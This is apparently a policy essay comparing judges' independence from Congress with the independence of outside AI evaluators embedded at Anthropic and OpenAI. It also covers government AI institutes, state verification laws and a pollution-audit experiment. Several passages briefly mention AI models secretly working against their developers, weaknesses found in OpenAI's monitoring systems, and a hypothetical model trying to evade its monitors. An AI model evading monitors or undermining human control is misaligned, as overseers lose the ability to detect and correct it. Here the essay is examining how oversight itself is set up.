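### An example with numbers

Suppose that a court values its preferred ruling at 10 and a milder ruling, which carries no risk of retaliation, at 6. The preferred ruling will bring retaliation with probability *p*, and retaliation would reduce its value to the court by 20, so its expected value is 10 − 20*p*. That falls below 6 once *p* exceeds 0.2. If the judges put the chance of retaliation at 10 per cent, the preferred ruling is worth 8 and they issue it. At 30 per cent it is worth 4, and they choose the milder one.

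In the second case Congress never retaliates, because the court gives it no reason to. Counting punishments therefore can't show whether the court is free, since there would also be none if Congress had never intended to retaliate. Telling the two situations apart requires looking at the rulings.

The example also shows how judges can lose by being too timid. Suppose the true chance of retaliation is 5 per cent but the judges believe it is 30 per cent. Their preferred ruling is actually worth 9, so they lose 3 each time they soften one. They never discover the mistake because they never issue the preferred ruling and see how Congress responds.

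Some courts, including the Supreme Court, can also refuse to hear a case. If the judges value a refusal at 7, they will refuse whenever they think the chance of retaliation is above 15 per cent, leaving no softened ruling to study.

### What happens when Congress is hostile

In *The Separation of Powers, Court Curbing, and Judicial Legitimacy* (2009), Clark tested whether bills to limit judicial power affect the Supreme Court. Clark counted every such bill introduced in Congress from 1877 to 2006 and compared each year's total with the number of federal laws the Court struck down the next year. The analysis allowed for differences between periods with different justices.

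When Congress introduced more bills in one year, the Court tended to strike down fewer laws in the next. The Court struck down 284 laws over the period, and Clark's model predicts that it would have struck down about 143 more if Congress had introduced no such bills. In the model, the Court strikes down roughly half as many laws after a year with ten or more bills as after a year with none, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 70 per cent.

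Hardly any of these bills become law, and many never receive a committee hearing. After interviewing three justices and ten former law clerks, Clark concluded that the justices see the bills more as a sign of public opinion than as a threat that might pass. Members of Congress introduce them to please voters, so a surge of bills suggests that the public is losing patience with the Court. One justice said that House members "really have their finger on the pulse of the public." Public support matters to the justices because they rely on other officials to carry out their rulings, and those officials can more easily ignore an unpopular court.

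If Clark is right, hostile bills should influence the Court more when they come from its political allies, who have less reason to exaggerate public anger. Clark finds a statistically clear effect when Congress and the Court are politically aligned, but not when one party controls Congress and most justices belong to the other. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the model's direct estimate of the difference between the two situations has a large margin of error and is in the opposite direction from Clark's prediction. Clark has somewhat better evidence that public opinion matters. The Court struck down fewer laws when its public support was lower, even after Clark controlled for the number of hostile bills.

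In *The Conditional Effectiveness of Legislative Threats* (2019), Alyx Mark and Michael Zilis studied the votes of individual justices and found that hostile bills mainly affected the chief justice and the justice at the Court's ideological centre. This fits the idea that justices are protecting the Court as an institution, since the chief justice speaks for the Court and the centre justice often decides which side wins.

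A count of bills is still a crude measure of the danger to the Court. Researchers disagree about why members of Congress introduce them. According to *Restraining the Court*, some point to policy differences between Congress and the Court, and others to the interests of parties and individual members. The justices may learn very little from a bill that its sponsor wrote to help a campaign.

### Fear, agreement or public opinion

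Another way to measure hostility is to estimate how far the justices' political views are from those of Congress. In *Congress, the Supreme Court, and Judicial Review*, Segal, Westerland and Lindquist (2011) used this method to test two possible reasons justices might hold back. They might expect Congress to overturn a ruling, or they might want to protect the Court's own powers. The researchers estimated each law's support in the current Congress and on the Court from the votes by which Congress had originally passed it. They found no sign that the justices worried about Congress overturning their rulings, but the Court did strike down fewer laws when it was ideologically distant from Congress.

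Segal had been a leading sceptic about congressional influence, having found in 1997 that Congress almost never constrained the justices when they interpreted ordinary laws. One of Segal's opponents in that debate reviewed the newer study for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend recent work. The reviewer saw no contradiction between the two results, because in both the justices seemed to care little whether Congress reversed a particular decision, while the newer study suggested that they did care about retaliation against the Court.

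Studies of decided cases miss the ones that the Court refuses to hear. It receives more than 8,000 petitions a year and usually accepts fewer than 100. Four justices must vote to accept a case, and their votes are secret, so the justices can easily avoid a fight with Congress by refusing to hear a case. In *Judicial Majoritarianism*, Hall and Ura (2015) therefore tracked laws instead of cases, checking whether the Court heard a challenge to each important federal law passed from 1949 to 2008 and then struck it down.

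The Court was less likely to strike down laws that had strong support in the current Congress, mainly because it rarely agreed to hear challenges to them. Hall and Ura then tried to determine whether the justices left these laws alone out of fear or because they agreed with them. Justices might agree with lawmakers because presidents and senators tend to choose justices who share their views, and because the events that change voters' minds may also change justices' minds. Hall and Ura found that the Court avoided challenging majorities when it was ideologically distant from Congress and had more reason to fear it. If agreement were the explanation, the pattern should have appeared when the justices shared lawmakers' views of a particular law.

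Not every study agrees. Hall and Ura discuss an earlier study by Ryan Owens, who examined 542 petitions from 1953 to 1993 and found no evidence that Congress or the president influenced which ones the justices accepted. Hall and Ura object that these petitions had already reached the justices' shortlist, so Owens would have missed any influence that led lawyers not to appeal or justices to keep risky cases off the list.

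The studies also disagree about when restraint is greatest. Clark found that hostile bills had the clearest effect when the Court and Congress were politically aligned. Segal and colleagues, and Hall and Ura, found more restraint when the two were far apart.

| Possible reason for restraint | When restraint should be greatest | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Congress is ideologically distant from the Court | Segal and colleagues, and Hall and Ura, found this pattern |
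| Agreement with Congress | The justices share lawmakers' views of a law | Hall and Ura looked for this pattern and did not find it |
| Concern about public opinion | The Court is losing public support | Clark found fewer laws struck down at such times |

Fear of Congress and concern about public opinion are especially hard to separate. When voters turn against the Court, many members of Congress do too, so the justices may be reacting to either group. Researchers can't make Congress hostile at random, so all these studies compare years or laws that also differ in other ways.

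The justices probably do restrain themselves under pressure from Congress, and a good deal of that restraint probably happens when they choose cases, though how much is uncertain. The research offers little evidence about trial judges, who must decide most of the cases that reach them. Case selection matters for any overseer that can choose what to examine, because dependence could influence that choice without changing the findings it publishes.

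### Whether money matters by itself

Most of this research groups budget threats with all of Congress's other threats against the courts, such as impeachment and limits on jurisdiction. Toma (1991), in *Congressional Influence and the Supreme Court*, studied the Court's budget separately, as a signal from Congress. *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions* cites Toma's work as evidence that Congress uses the budget to show approval or disapproval of the Court's decisions.

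The justices would find such a signal hard to interpret, because inflation, security needs and disputes over the national budget also affect how much the Court receives. A justice could have learned little from the government-wide freeze of 2025, for example, about what Congress thought of a particular ruling. Even if Congress does reward and punish the Court through its budget, the justices may not change their rulings in response.

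Judge Richard Arnold, who had chaired the Judicial Conference's budget committee, wrote in 1996 that no member of Congress had ever threatened to cut the courts' money because of judges' decisions. "That does not happen, even though they may think it sometimes," he added, in a passage that Ferejohn and Kramer quote. Members did ask judges for their views on matters such as which crimes federal prosecutors should pursue, and the judges answered.

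The tone can be friendly when justices testify before Congress. When Kagan and Barrett did so in 2026, Senator John Boozman said they were now giving an argument instead of hearing one, according to Wake Up To Politics' *A Supreme Court Role Reversal*.

Ferejohn and Kramer see an implied threat in even polite congressional hearings. Arnold's account is good evidence that judges and Congress don't openly bargain over rulings. It cannot rule out that judges avoid rulings that would offend Congress, because Congress would then have no need to threaten them. But courteous hearings alone don't show that judges are afraid, so evidence that they defer to Congress has to come from their rulings.

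State courts offer more variety. From 2008 to 2016, state legislators introduced more than 1,200 bills aimed at their courts. Catalano (2025) argues for better measures than a simple count, including which level of court the bills target. But evidence from state courts is harder to interpret, because most state judges must win elections or reappointment. Judges who yield to legislators may be protecting their own jobs rather than their court.

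Kansas legislators explicitly threatened the funding of the state's courts. The state supreme court had angered them by ordering more spending on schools. In 2014 the legislature took away that court's power to choose the chief judge of each trial court district and gave it to the district's judges. One chief judge sued. In 2015, while the case was pending, the legislature passed a judiciary budget with a clause that would cancel the whole appropriation if a court struck down the 2014 law.

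A trial judge struck down the law in September 2015, even though retaliation was certain on paper and would have been enormously damaging. The worked example would have predicted that the judge would uphold the law. The courts stayed open because the judge put the ruling on hold during the appeal and another judge, in a separate case, temporarily blocked the funding cancellation. In December the state supreme court upheld the first judge's decision in *Solomon v. State*. The legislature repealed the funding clause early in 2016.

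The judges may have doubted that the legislature would close the courts, since this would have halted criminal trials and harmed the legislators' voters. They were also defending the judiciary's authority over its own affairs, which they may have valued more than the outcome of an ordinary case. The Kansas case shows that judges can defy even an explicit threat to their funding, but it is weaker evidence about how they respond to a modest threat in a case that matters less to them.

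### Why Congress might hold back anyway

Ferejohn and Kramer attribute Congress's restraint to judges' caution, but Congress may have its own reasons. Whittington, in *Legislative sanctions and the strategic environment of judicial review* (2003), argues that Congress's tools are blunt, so legislators who weaken a court over one decision also put at risk future decisions they would like. They should attack only if the harm from rulings they dislike exceeds the benefit of rulings they like plus the political damage from attacking. For example, if they put the harm at 10, the benefit at 7 and the political damage at 5, they will leave the court alone.

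A friendly court can benefit Congress by striking down laws that have failed in ways their sponsors did not foresee, keeping policies stable after an election, and disciplining other officials. In the early nineteenth century, for example, Congress sometimes granted the same piece of western land to two people. The Supreme Court protected the earlier owner's rights, in effect correcting Congress's mistakes.

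In *When Courts and Congress Collide* (2006), the legal scholar Charles Gardner Geyh argues that Congress gradually came to accept a custom against using its powers to punish judges for their decisions. This would help explain why the Senate rejected Roosevelt's court-packing plan in 1937.

Politicians may also block one another's attacks on the courts. *Conditions for Judicial Independence* (2006), by three scholars writing as McNollgast, presents a mathematical model of courts, Congress and the president. In the model, divided government protects the courts because one chamber or the president can block an attack. Courts are weaker when the same side controls Congress and the presidency.

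In the model, Congress can also control the Supreme Court indirectly. If Congress creates many more lower courts and agencies, the Court can review only a smaller share of their decisions and has to tolerate a wider range of outcomes, even if Congress hasn't cut its budget or jurisdiction.

If Whittington or Geyh is right, judges have less to fear than Ferejohn and Kramer suppose, and some judicial caution may be unnecessary. But these protections can disappear without any change in the law, because a new majority in Congress may find the courts less useful or may no longer respect the custom.

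### Written protections in other countries

In *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing*, an article for American state appeals judges, Versteeg (2026) writes that judges in several established democracies have recently faced attempts to limit their independence after unwelcome rulings. Courts have challenged some of these measures but have also sometimes lost independence.

*Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (Melton and Ginsburg, 2014) compares the protections for judges in many countries' constitutions, such as secure tenure and salaries, with measures of how independent the courts were in practice. Only the rules on selecting and removing judges were associated with greater independence. Those rules worked best in combination, since making judges hard to dismiss does less good if one politician can choose them all.

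Countries that adopt strong protections may already be more willing to respect judges, so the comparison does not prove that the rules caused the independence. It does suggest that Article III's limits on removing judges matter more than its guarantee of their pay. Melton and Ginsburg included protections for judges' salaries but not for court budgets, so their results do not show whether a written guarantee of a court's funding would make its judges more independent.

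## Who pays for AI oversight now, and who sets its scope?

As of December 2026, the closest outside scrutiny of AI developers happens under private agreements, most of them less than three months old. Government bodies in Washington, London and Brussels also test or supervise AI models, and several American states have passed laws on independent verification. An overseer's independence depends on who sets its budget, who selects it, who sets its scope and access, who can end the arrangement, and who controls publication. Under the private agreements, the developer holds most of these powers but often does not pay the evaluator.

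### METR's team inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit, had begun work with "employee-like access".

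The team's six members have company computers, desks and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report on the announcement. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. It withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors, so a leak could be damaging, and because the information rarely matters to a risk assessment. Anthropic can approve an exception when it does matter. The six work under an enforceable contract and are walled off from the rest of METR.

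Anthropic extends access and publication rights in stages. A new evaluator sees only what Anthropic selects for a narrow study and needs approval to publish. A more trusted evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require it to remove information in agreed categories. METR is so far the only evaluator with employee-like access, but its publication rights are no broader than those of evaluators at the middle stage. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it makes the final decision on whether a passage belongs to an agreed category. METR may tell readers what access it had.

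Two METR publications from the autumn show how Anthropic has used such powers. The first, a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, came out on 20 October under older terms that let Anthropic block the review or delete any part of it. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic deleted nothing and that METR did not change its conclusions. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misbehaving models had been low in July, but thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards.

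The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than it had described three weeks earlier. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

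Anthropic left a critical review unchanged and cut much of a report full of commercial secrets, which is consistent with the reason it gave. But readers of the second report have to trust METR on much of the reasoning because they cannot examine the evidence behind it.

Anthropic does not pay for METR's assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for this work, though companies give it access and tokens (the units in which developers measure and charge for the use of a model). METR is funded largely by donations, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would lose its access to the company but keep its staff. A federal court is in nearly the opposite position, because Congress can withhold its funding while the court keeps its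 statutory authority to hear most cases.

Other evaluators have less access. In July, SecureBio, a research organisation that works on biological threats, published a trial review of Anthropic's writing on chemical and biological weapons. It received the unredacted text and 110 pages of supporting material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. SecureBio is now reviewing a later report, and Anthropic has said it will consider wider access after that.

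### Anthropic's paid contract with Accenture

Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, in a partnership led by Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). The evaluators will try to make models misbehave, assess whether the models act as their developers intend, and test the safeguards around them. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

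Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. In the same announcement, it wrote that the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government, and that it was paying because neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also an important customer of Anthropic, with the largest deployment of its programming tool, Claude Code.

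Anthropic's definition of independence requires that an evaluator hold no shares in the company it examines and not depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets this definition depends on whether one considers the whole company or only Faculty, whose people do the evaluating. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, which the announcement does not suggest, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's yearly revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose that, but the same sum would matter far more to Faculty, whose managers would have to explain the loss of the contract.

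Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, so the contract has to settle both. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### OpenAI's four assessors

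In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as four organisations that would work inside the company. OpenAI agreed a separate scope with each. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

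The terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, are the most fully documented. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week project, starting in early December, to check whether OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception. Transluce staff will see several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests and many transcripts. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee in advance, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

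Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and workspace. Transluce controls the text of its report, except that OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI has not released. It can tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes between the two sides. Transluce can therefore appeal above the managers whose work it is examining, but the committee is still within OpenAI's own structure.

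Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has sent a larger team, of six people, to work inside OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will examine whether training rewards a model for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect it from the model's reasoning.

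Apollo will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding simply for being unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee tells the team something important in conversation, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI against misquotation and gossip, but an employee's warning, if no document supports it, reaches the public only with OpenAI's agreement.

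METR's first job at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI's agreement limits the assessment to it. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several new weaknesses in those systems in three weeks of testing.

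Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will instead help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire's assessment could well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to technical help for a developer than to an audit on the public's behalf.

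### Gifts from employees and free computing

An evaluator can refuse a developer's fee and still receive money that originated with that developer. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 6 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal wealth of OpenAI employees and 32 per cent from that of Anthropic employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves. By November 2026 Transluce had done no paid evaluations, though its policy allows them if it discloses the payment.

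These donors cannot direct Transluce's research, and there is no sign that their employers asked them to give. But more than a third of a year's income came from people whose wealth probably rises and falls with the AI industry. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, and employees of OpenAI's rival Anthropic gave five times as much as OpenAI's own employees, so a reader could suspect Transluce of harshness as easily as leniency. The percentages may also understate the connection, because Transluce counts only people who were employees when they gave, leaving out anyone who had already resigned with shares.

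Free computing credits make evaluators depend more directly on developers. A thorough evaluation may run a model many thousands of times, so a developer that supplies the credits influences how many tests an evaluator can run. A small nonprofit that declines them may have to test less. Transluce's policy is to accept such credits and disclose them in the research that uses them. METR reports that it uses donated tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

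Disclosure lets readers judge these ties, but it does not replace the funding. An evaluator that loses its donated credits must either raise more money or run a smaller study.

### Three government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. The department created it as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025, putting more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. No act of Congress established it or defined its powers. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2026, a small sum compared with the $71 million that METR raised in six months, even if METR's donors pay that money over several years.

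CAISI's director answers to the commerce secretary, and no law protects the director from dismissal. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Chris Fall would take the post. The government funds CAISI, but much of its access to unreleased models has depended on voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in 2024.

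The UK AI Security Institute is larger, with funding of about £66 million a year by its own account. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the secretary of state can change its work without new legislation. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its scope but left its staff and budget in place. The institute also relies on developers' consent to test models before release.

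The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the office by a decision in January 2024 and placed it inside the Commission's digital policy department. Press reports at the time put the office's initial budget at €46.5 million. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, is the commissioner responsible for the office. The Commission can move the head of the office to another post.

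The AI Office's scope is based on legislation, the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the bodies described here, only the AI Office can inspect a developer's systems without the developer's agreement. The office depends on the Commission, which might hesitate to use these powers during a trade dispute.

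| Arrangement | Who sets the budget | Who picks the evaluator | Who sets scope and access | Who can end it | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR and its donors; Anthropic supplies equipment | Anthropic, with METR's consent | Anthropic, which grants broad access with exclusions | Either side; no law requires it | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions |
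| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic pays; both firms invest | Anthropic | The contract between them | Either side, under the contract | The contract; no common standard exists |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | OpenAI | OpenAI and Apollo agree a scope | Runs for four months | Apollo, subject to redactions and OpenAI's confirmation of employees' statements |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Goodfire is a commercial firm using its own software | OpenAI | OpenAI and Goodfire agree a scope | Either side can decline to continue | Goodfire publishes some findings; most are for OpenAI |
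| METR at OpenAI | METR takes no payment | OpenAI | OpenAI chose the training run; METR sets priorities within it | Ends with the agreed assessments | METR, subject to redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | OpenAI decides on requests for more access | Runs for six weeks; both sides intend a sequel | Transluce, subject to redactions and silence on unreleased models |
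| US CAISI | Congress and the Commerce Department | The department appoints the director | The department; developers by agreement | The department or Congress | The department, within its agreements with developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government, with Parliament's approval | The department | Ministers; developers by agreement | The government | The institute and department, within their agreements |
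| EU AI Office | The Commission, within the EU budget | The Commission | The AI Act and the Commission | The Commission can reorganise the office; changing its legal powers takes new legislation | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |

### State laws

American states have begun to give private verifiers a legal role. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes four laws enacted in 2026. Kalkar, Chowdhury and their colleagues belong to evaluation organisations and have a stake in the market these laws create, but their survey is useful because the laws differ greatly in what they require.

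California's SB 813, passed in September, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate a body as an IVO if it demonstrates expertise, independence and documented methods. Would-be IVOs must obtain the designation by 2028, but no developer has to use one, so a designated IVO still has to find customers. The governor can dismiss the agency's secretary, the official who vouches for the IVOs' independence, at any time. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

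From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to undergo an independent audit on catastrophic risks every year. This guarantees work for auditors, which California's law does not. But under such a requirement, the company usually hires and pays its own auditor, so any auditor could still lose its client.

Under a pilot programme in Connecticut's HB 5222, the state can select up to five expert-led organisations to assess AI systems against standards that it sets. These verifiers have less reason to please developers and more reason to please the officials who might renew or expand the pilot. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study whether independent verification organisations would work.

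New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It also creates a public oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department can charge each large developer a share of the office's costs. This resembles a pooled levy, although the money supports a regulator rather than private auditors. No single developer can reduce the office's income by complaining about it, but the state legislature still approves the department's spending, and the governor appoints the superintendent who runs the department.

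### Federal proposals

Congress has passed none of the main federal proposals. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have CAISI license most of the IVOs that assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July with bipartisan support, would require an assessment every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce, as Kalkar and colleagues report. With licensing alone, a developer could still choose and pay the licensed IVO it prefers.

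By December there were three rival plans, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, and they would no longer need a developer's invitation to enter.

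The regulator's place in the government matters as much as its powers. An office inside the Commerce Department answers to a secretary whom the president can dismiss at will, and it has to ask Congress for money each year unless Congress lets it fund itself through fees. Congress could pass a law protecting the office's head from removal, but the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on presidents' power to fire officials makes such protection less reliable. All three plans would reduce the developers' control over the scope of oversight and increase the president's.

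### Why access does for an evaluator what jurisdiction does for a court

Even a judge with secure tenure and pay cannot rule on a case that Congress has sent elsewhere. Similarly, an evaluator can only make findings about what it has access to. A company that controls access can therefore avoid an unwelcome finding without threatening the evaluator or interfering with its funding.

A hypothetical developer has carried out ten training runs, one of which contains clear evidence that a model tried to evade its monitors. It lets an evaluator inspect three. If the developer picks the three at random, the evaluator has a 30 per cent chance of seeing the troubled run. If the developer excludes runs it regards as commercially sensitive, and the troubled run is among them, the chance is zero. If the evaluator can instead read the monitoring records for all ten runs before choosing three, and those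 records lead it to the troubled run four times out of five, the chance is at least 80 per cent. The evaluator is equally honest and well paid in all three cases, and whenever it misses the troubled run, it could truthfully report that it had found nothing wrong.

Timing also limits access. Evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught a recent incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the incident arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside a company long before customers see it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model is running, which testing the model alone cannot establish. Apollo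 wants to be an embedded evaluator and would benefit if others accepted this argument, but the argument does not rest on trusting Apollo.

METR's record illustrates how much evaluators depend on invitations from developers. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. It wrote the other three without a company's involvement, and all three concern models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR can also test a released commercial model as an ordinary customer, but it needs an invitation to test an unreleased one.

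Developers can narrow an evaluator's scope after the work is done by controlling what is published. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR wrote a confidential report for each developer, the developers approved what could be disclosed, and METR then wrote the public version. Transluce will be able to study an internal OpenAI model but not publish results about it. The nearest judicial equivalent would be a court that could hear a case but had to keep its judgment secret.

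In some respects, evaluators are in a weaker position than courts. Congress has to pass a public law to strip jurisdiction, and the people whose cases can no longer be heard can complain. A company can refuse an evaluator's request for access in an email. This is why Apollo and Transluce negotiated the right to disclose what they could not examine or explain. That right only helps when evaluators know they have been refused something, because they cannot report that a document is missing if they never suspected it existed.

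Courts also decide whether a law has removed their jurisdiction over a case, as the Supreme Court did in *Yerger* and *Boumediene*. An embedded evaluator has no such power. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Anthropic decides whether a sentence in METR's report contains protected information. The EU AI Office is in a stronger position because its right to examine a model comes from a law, and a developer that objects must go to court.

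Unlimited access could also cause problems, because developers have real secrets, some of which could help criminals or rivals, and an evaluator that works with several companies could leak them by accident. Kalkar and colleagues propose that lawmakers define which systems need independent verification, based on factors such as the severity of possible harm and the number of people affected. Verifiers would apply those criteria without choosing for themselves which risks deserve regulation. A legislature, rather than the developer, would then define the scope of oversight, just as American judges have always depended on a legislature to define theirs.

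## Do auditors find less when the audited company pays them?

They often do, at least when the company also chooses the auditor and can replace it. The strongest evidence is a randomised experiment on polluting factories in India, in which auditors working under new rules made about 80 per cent fewer false reports. Research on credit ratings and bank supervision partly supports this conclusion, with important exceptions. There is no comparable experiment on AI developers.

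### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Most of the factories in the later experiment hired and paid a private firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent its report to the state's pollution regulator. The scheme's safeguards required auditors to have scientific qualifications and be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to disqualify firms that filed false reports.

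The safeguards failed. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that regulators, auditors and factories all agreed the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, auditors probably skipped some measurements and invented the results.

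The researchers and the regulator tested a different arrangement in Gujarat's two largest cities. Of 473 factories, they randomly placed 233 under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
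3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of factories audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

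Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but rechecks found that 59 per cent did. For most factories, the auditors had reported readings just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look implausible.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
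| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. The new rules greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore can't have come from honest firms choosing to join the new scheme, or simply from firms having more money, since a richer firm could have done better work at all the factories it audited.

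Factories under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL, a research network to which the experimenters belong, puts the reduction at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and among the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit.

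The size of the reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers thought the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories had a history of violations and their other samples were also very dirty.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Every factory under the new rules got the same package of changes, and the sample was too small to test each change separately.

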